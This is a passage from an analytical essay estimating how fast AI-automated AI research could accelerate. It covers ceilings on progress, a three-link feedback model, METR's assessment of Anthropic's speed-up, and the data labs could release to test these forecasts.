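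Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much room for improvement would remain after AI has taken over AI research, to simulate how far an explosion might go. Their estimate was 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or a millionfold to ten-quadrillionfold gain. At a threefold gain each year, that much progress would take about 13 to 34 years, or less with a strong feedback loop.

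The report's estimates of gains beyond the brain's efficiency come from interviews about possible improvements and how large they might be, with the results reviewed by other people. The report describes these estimates as especially speculative. A reply in the comments on the report accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range. A wider range would give more weight both to very large explosions and to a ceiling close to the present level.

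Growth data can't narrow this range much. On a logistic curve whose ceiling is a million times the present level, today's percentage growth rate is only one part in a million below its maximum. With a ceiling ten times higher, it would be one part in ten million below, a difference no measurement of AI progress could detect.

Economic models have to assume a ceiling for the same reason. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, includes maximum levels of hardware and software efficiency, and growth slows as efficiency approaches them. Users can set these levels to match their own beliefs, so a plateau in the model's forecasts reflects a ceiling that someone chose.

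### From the first system to physical law

Ord lists six places where an intelligence explosion might stop. From the nearest to the furthest, they are:

1. **The starting system.** A weakness in the AI that begins the process may stop it early.
2. **Training data.** Much knowledge about the world never gets written down, so some skills may be impossible to train.
3. **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible use of the same compute.
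4. **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
5. **Available resources.** An optimal mind still needs matter and energy. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
6. **Intelligence itself.** Even an ideal reasoner has to run experiments, can't predict chaotic systems far ahead, and will lose a game from a hopeless position.

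Invention could raise or remove every ceiling except the last two. A better starting system or new sources of data could remove the first two, a different kind of algorithm would raise the third, and a new kind of chip would raise the fourth, much as shale drilling raised Hubbert's ceiling on oil production. We therefore can't be sure of any ceiling low enough to matter soon, and the last two are too high to help much in forecasting the next few decades.

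The nearer limits are still worth measuring for a forecast because they affect when growth slows, even if the slowdown is temporary. The table gives the best available measurement of each.

| Limit | What to measure | Current reading | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | 2.58 or −0.10, depending on the model | Caps speed if below 1; can move |
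| Algorithms that need scale | Efficiency gains in small and large models | 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year | May cap the level for a given supply of compute |
| Training and other slow steps | Generation time | Releases a few months apart; full cycle unknown | Caps speed; can move |
| Chips and power | Growth in computing capacity | 2.6-fold a year | Delays; also caps speed if compute is a bottleneck |
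| Money | Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | Nearly $700 billion expected in 2026 | Delays |
| Human-written data | Supply of new text compared with need | May run out this decade | Delays |
| Feedback | Results on work that a computer can't check | No model met Epoch AI's employee standard | May cap the level of some skills; can move |
| Better algorithms | Distance to the most efficient software possible | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, very uncertain | Caps the level |
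| Physical law | Energy per operation compared with Landauer's limit | Roughly 100,000 times above the minimum | Hard cap on computation from a given power supply |

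## Measuring the feedback loop directly

To measure the feedback loop, we need to know how much more research a better AI model makes possible and how much that research improves the next model. Growth curves are poor evidence for either, because more money or a new training method can change a curve's shape in the same way feedback does.

Davidson divides the loop into three links, with computing power held fixed:

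1. A more capable model supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More effort produces a more capable model.

Each link has an elasticity, and growth accelerates without outside help if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1. Suppose 1% more efficient AI supplies 0.8% more labour, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to effort, and 1% more effort sustains a 2% gain in efficiency. The product is 0.8, so growth slows. If the second elasticity were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the product would be 1.12 and growth would accelerate.

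### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the whole loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

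The team measured progress on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges the speed-up to be about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

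When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The AECI, like the ECI, is roughly logarithmic, so if Anthropic's scores have simply moved from one straight line to a steeper one, growth is faster but still exponential. A year of data is too little to tell whether the line is still getting steeper.

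METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

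Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can roughly check the 1.9 figure against public benchmark scores, but they have no public information for checking the 80% figure, which matters more for the feedback loop.

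The estimate already has practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

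### One speed-up, several possible causes

OpenAI's progress sped up by a similar amount a year earlier, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now includes comments on METR's report, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the slope of the best ECI scores roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models produced almost all of that change, and Anthropic's showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, with Anthropic's speedup coming later possibly because it was later to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

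This would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the baseline, which runs to October 2025. METR had internal evidence on the cause and still credits AI with most of the current speed-up, so nostalgebraist's explanation may be wrong. Even so, it shows that a company's growth rate can double without much help from AI.

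The shape of the acceleration also depends on which models are plotted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, left out the Sonnet models and drew a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. This combination of a jump and a smaller acceleration also fits the data quite well.

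A different objection concerns compute. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI makes them more productive, Anthropic has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to estimate the effect:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

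In this model, doubling the speed with labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute doubles too, twice as much labour is enough, though that labour alone would have raised the speed by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra research compute is taken into account.

That compute counts as feedback in the wider economic loop if better AI earned the money for the chips or made them worth buying. It does not count when the question is whether software improvements alone could cause explosive progress.

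### Shorter timelines and a somewhat likelier explosion

Davidson sees METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A revised version, Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), emphasizes the second point more but still calls the update moderate.

Davidson now thinks the first link, from capability to labour, is much stronger, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in research labour. On the second link, progress roughly doubled in speed even though compute growth had not accelerated. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, according to which extra labour makes little difference unless compute growth speeds up too. A bottleneck could still appear later, especially if many algorithmic improvements depend on ever-larger training runs.

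Davidson makes a smaller update on the third link, which runs from effort to capability. Some recent progress came because AI had become easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning. Progress did speed up, so anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour has to attribute more of the speed-up to the third link.

That last argument is sound for the past year but less so for the future. If reinforcement learning is one S-curve in a series, progress during its steep part will make the returns to research look better than they will be once the method's gains level off. The argument about the second link is also weak because it assumes that research compute did not accelerate, which Tadepalli disputes. Anthropic could settle this dispute by publishing its monthly research compute since 2024.

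Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) notes that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think further progress will need data from other fields. METR's assessment is also limited because it has no evidence about progress after AI research is automated.

Even without acceleration, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, and doubts that society could handle it.

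### From better models to more research

The first link is the easiest to study from outside. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated it in July 2026 from a single number, Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. (Others at METR disagree with the modelling.) Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest model, output rises with the square root of the amount of code:

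researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Here an uplift of 2.83 means that each researcher does as much in a day as they used to do in 2.83 days. The square root comes from assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but changing the elasticity makes surprisingly little difference.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
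|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

With a low elasticity, research needs code and other work in fairly fixed proportions. Researchers would then spend most of their day on the other work, so they would need a very large speed-up per hour of coding to produce eight times as much code. With a high elasticity, they would code nearly all day and need only about a fourfold speed-up. The two effects almost cancel out. This is partly luck, since they cancel best when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

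The result depends more on Kwa's other assumptions. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding instead of half, the uplift would be 1.9. AI may speed up routine code more than important code, which would lower the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Dividing the increase in code by a mid-range value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

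Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. In Greenblatt's model, that would make AI progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to METR's estimate of 1.9, which comes from quite different evidence. Both estimates have wide ranges, so the match may be a coincidence.

Other estimates of the uplift are much higher. Cotra works backwards from METR's finding. If training compute supplies a third of AI progress and keeps growing at its old pace, software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift would have to be the square of 2.5, or about six. Cotra's range is four to nine, rising to perhaps ten by now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold uplift from the company's internal models.

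Cotra assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so the calculation can't show that it did. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, the uplift needed is far smaller. The staff reports are separate but weak evidence. In the trial mentioned above, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

A trial that randomly assigned developers to work with or without AI would be more convincing, but many developers now refuse to work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this by giving everyone AI and randomly assigning the model. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

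This design measures how much labour an improvement in the model adds, which is what the first link requires. For example, if two models were 10 ECI points apart, a 1.8-fold speed-up would be about 6% per point, compounded. METR's pilot used only one task, speeding up a script, and a computer can easily check the result.

Making a script faster is engineering, but research also requires people to choose and judge ideas. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, described the acceleration in April 2026 as concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

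If that remains true, human judgment will become the bottleneck as everything else speeds up, and the first link will weaken.

### Trying the numbers

Even a tenfold uplift would not necessarily push the feedback loop past its threshold. Suppose all of Cotra's tenfold gain arrived during the past year, when Anthropic's scores were rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's graph. Cunningham and colleagues equate 4.5 ECI points with a doubling of efficiency. If AECI points represent the same gain, each 1% increase in efficiency brought roughly 0.52% more labour.

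With Greenblatt's 0.55 for the second link and returns to research of 1 for the third, the product is

0.52 × 0.55 × 1 = 0.28

If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the third link rises to about 2.1 and the product to 0.6. The product is well below 1 at either growth rate. But if the tenfold uplift arrived during the last 10 of the 29 points, the first link is about 1.5, and the product is 0.8 with threefold efficiency growth or 1.7 with tenfold.

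So the same headline figures are consistent with a loop far below the threshold and with one well above it. To narrow the range, we would need to know when the uplift arrived as well as how large it is. The low figures don't conflict with METR's finding, because a loop below 1 can still amplify growth in compute and staff.

### What AI companies could release

Companies already hold most of the missing data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of measures for tracking how much of AI research is automated and what follows from it. Several bear on the links above:

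- **Capability to labour:** trials that compare people and AI on research tasks, staff surveys, and records of how researchers spend their time.
- **Labour to effort:** the number of researchers, how a company divides its compute among different uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people.

Time records would be especially useful with Kwa's method. If Anthropic's researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, code and other work are complements, whereas if they spend 83%, they are substitutes. The method's uplift estimate would be almost the same either way, but the 17% figure would be a sign that work other than coding was already limiting research.

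Chan and colleagues stress that no single measure tracks automation well. For example, headcount could fall because AI had replaced researchers or because the company was short of money, and compute records would help distinguish the two. Their other measures cover how well people oversee the AI doing the research. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. This would partly address Anthropic's concern about helping competitors.

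Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on the share of its AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. The figures on AI's share of research and on compute would help measure the first two links. To measure the third, outsiders would also need estimates of algorithmic progress, which Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

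Cunningham and colleagues' calculation shows why these figures should be reported together. The calculation requires growth in efficiency, growth in research effort and the productivity boost from AI, ideally from the same company over the same period, but they had to combine published estimates.

Releasing past data would still leave the second link uncertain, because companies usually increase labour and compute together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each, which would separate their effects. A company could run a small version of this experiment by giving a few teams better AI while freezing their compute for three months. If those teams sped up as much as the others, compute would not yet be much of a bottleneck, at least for experiments small enough to fit in their allocation.

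### What each regime predicts

The table compares what the three kinds of growth predict for five measurements. A tick marks a prediction that fits existing data, so a row with several ticks doesn't yet distinguish between the kinds of growth. Rows without ticks have too little public data to test any of the predictions.

| Measurement | Explosive | Logistic | Step-wise | Data so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
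| Growth rate as capability rises | Keeps rising ✓ | Falls, but can rise first if feedback is strong ✓ | Rises and falls with each method ✓ | Roughly doubled at Anthropic |
| Progress per unit of research effort | May fall, but extra AI labour more than makes up for it | Falls towards zero near the ceiling | Falls, then recovers with each new method | Estimates of algorithmic progress redacted |
| Generation time | Shortens, or each generation brings larger gains | Can shorten, but gains eventually shrink | Short within a method, longer when a new one is needed | Release dates only |
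| Progress when compute stalls | Keeps accelerating if software alone drives it | Continues, but slows near the ceiling | Continues until the current method runs out | None, since compute is still growing |
| Timing of jumps | Jumps, if any, come closer together ✓ | No repeated jumps | Irregular ✓ | Breaks at OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 |

The first row has the best data but does the least to separate the regimes. The simplest logistic has a growth rate that falls from the start, so Anthropic's acceleration counts against it. The acceleration doesn't count against a logistic with a returns exponent above 1, whose growth rate rises before the ceiling takes effect. The breaks in the last row fit step-wise growth most naturally, but they also fit explosive growth, because two breaks at different companies can't show whether jumps are getting closer together.

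Falling progress per unit of effort is easy to mistake for a sign that research is nearing a ceiling. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 in Jones's equation, a hundredfold rise in efficiency cuts the percentage growth from a given research effort by 84%. But AI labour has also grown a hundredfold, which multiplies growth by about 16, so growth ends up 2.5 times as fast. A study that reported only the 84% fall would seem to show research stalling when it was in fact accelerating.

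A stall in compute growth would separate the regimes better than any other event in the table. If progress kept accelerating for several model generations on a fixed stock of chips, software feedback would have to be strong. A slowdown could come from a nearby ceiling, an exhausted method or a shortage of experiments, and researchers would need the table's second row to tell these causes apart. They could test for a shortage of experiments by giving some teams more compute, and for an exhausted method by checking whether gains had ended in one kind of training or in all of them.

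If scores don't stall, forecasters can at least watch how fast they grow. The next table shows how many points Anthropic's scores would gain if growth returned to the old rate of about 15 points a year, stayed at 29, or rose steadily by 50% over the year.

| Pace | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 8 | 15 |
| Stays at the new rate | 14.5 | 29 |
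| Rises by half over the year | 16 | 36 |

Six months would probably be enough to detect a return to the old pace, but not further acceleration, since the last two rows would differ by less than two points. dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between unreleased and public models that have the same date and may be versions of the same model. After twelve months, the last two rows would differ by about seven points, which would be much easier to detect. By then, on the accelerating path, Anthropic would have made more than two years' worth of progress at its old pace.
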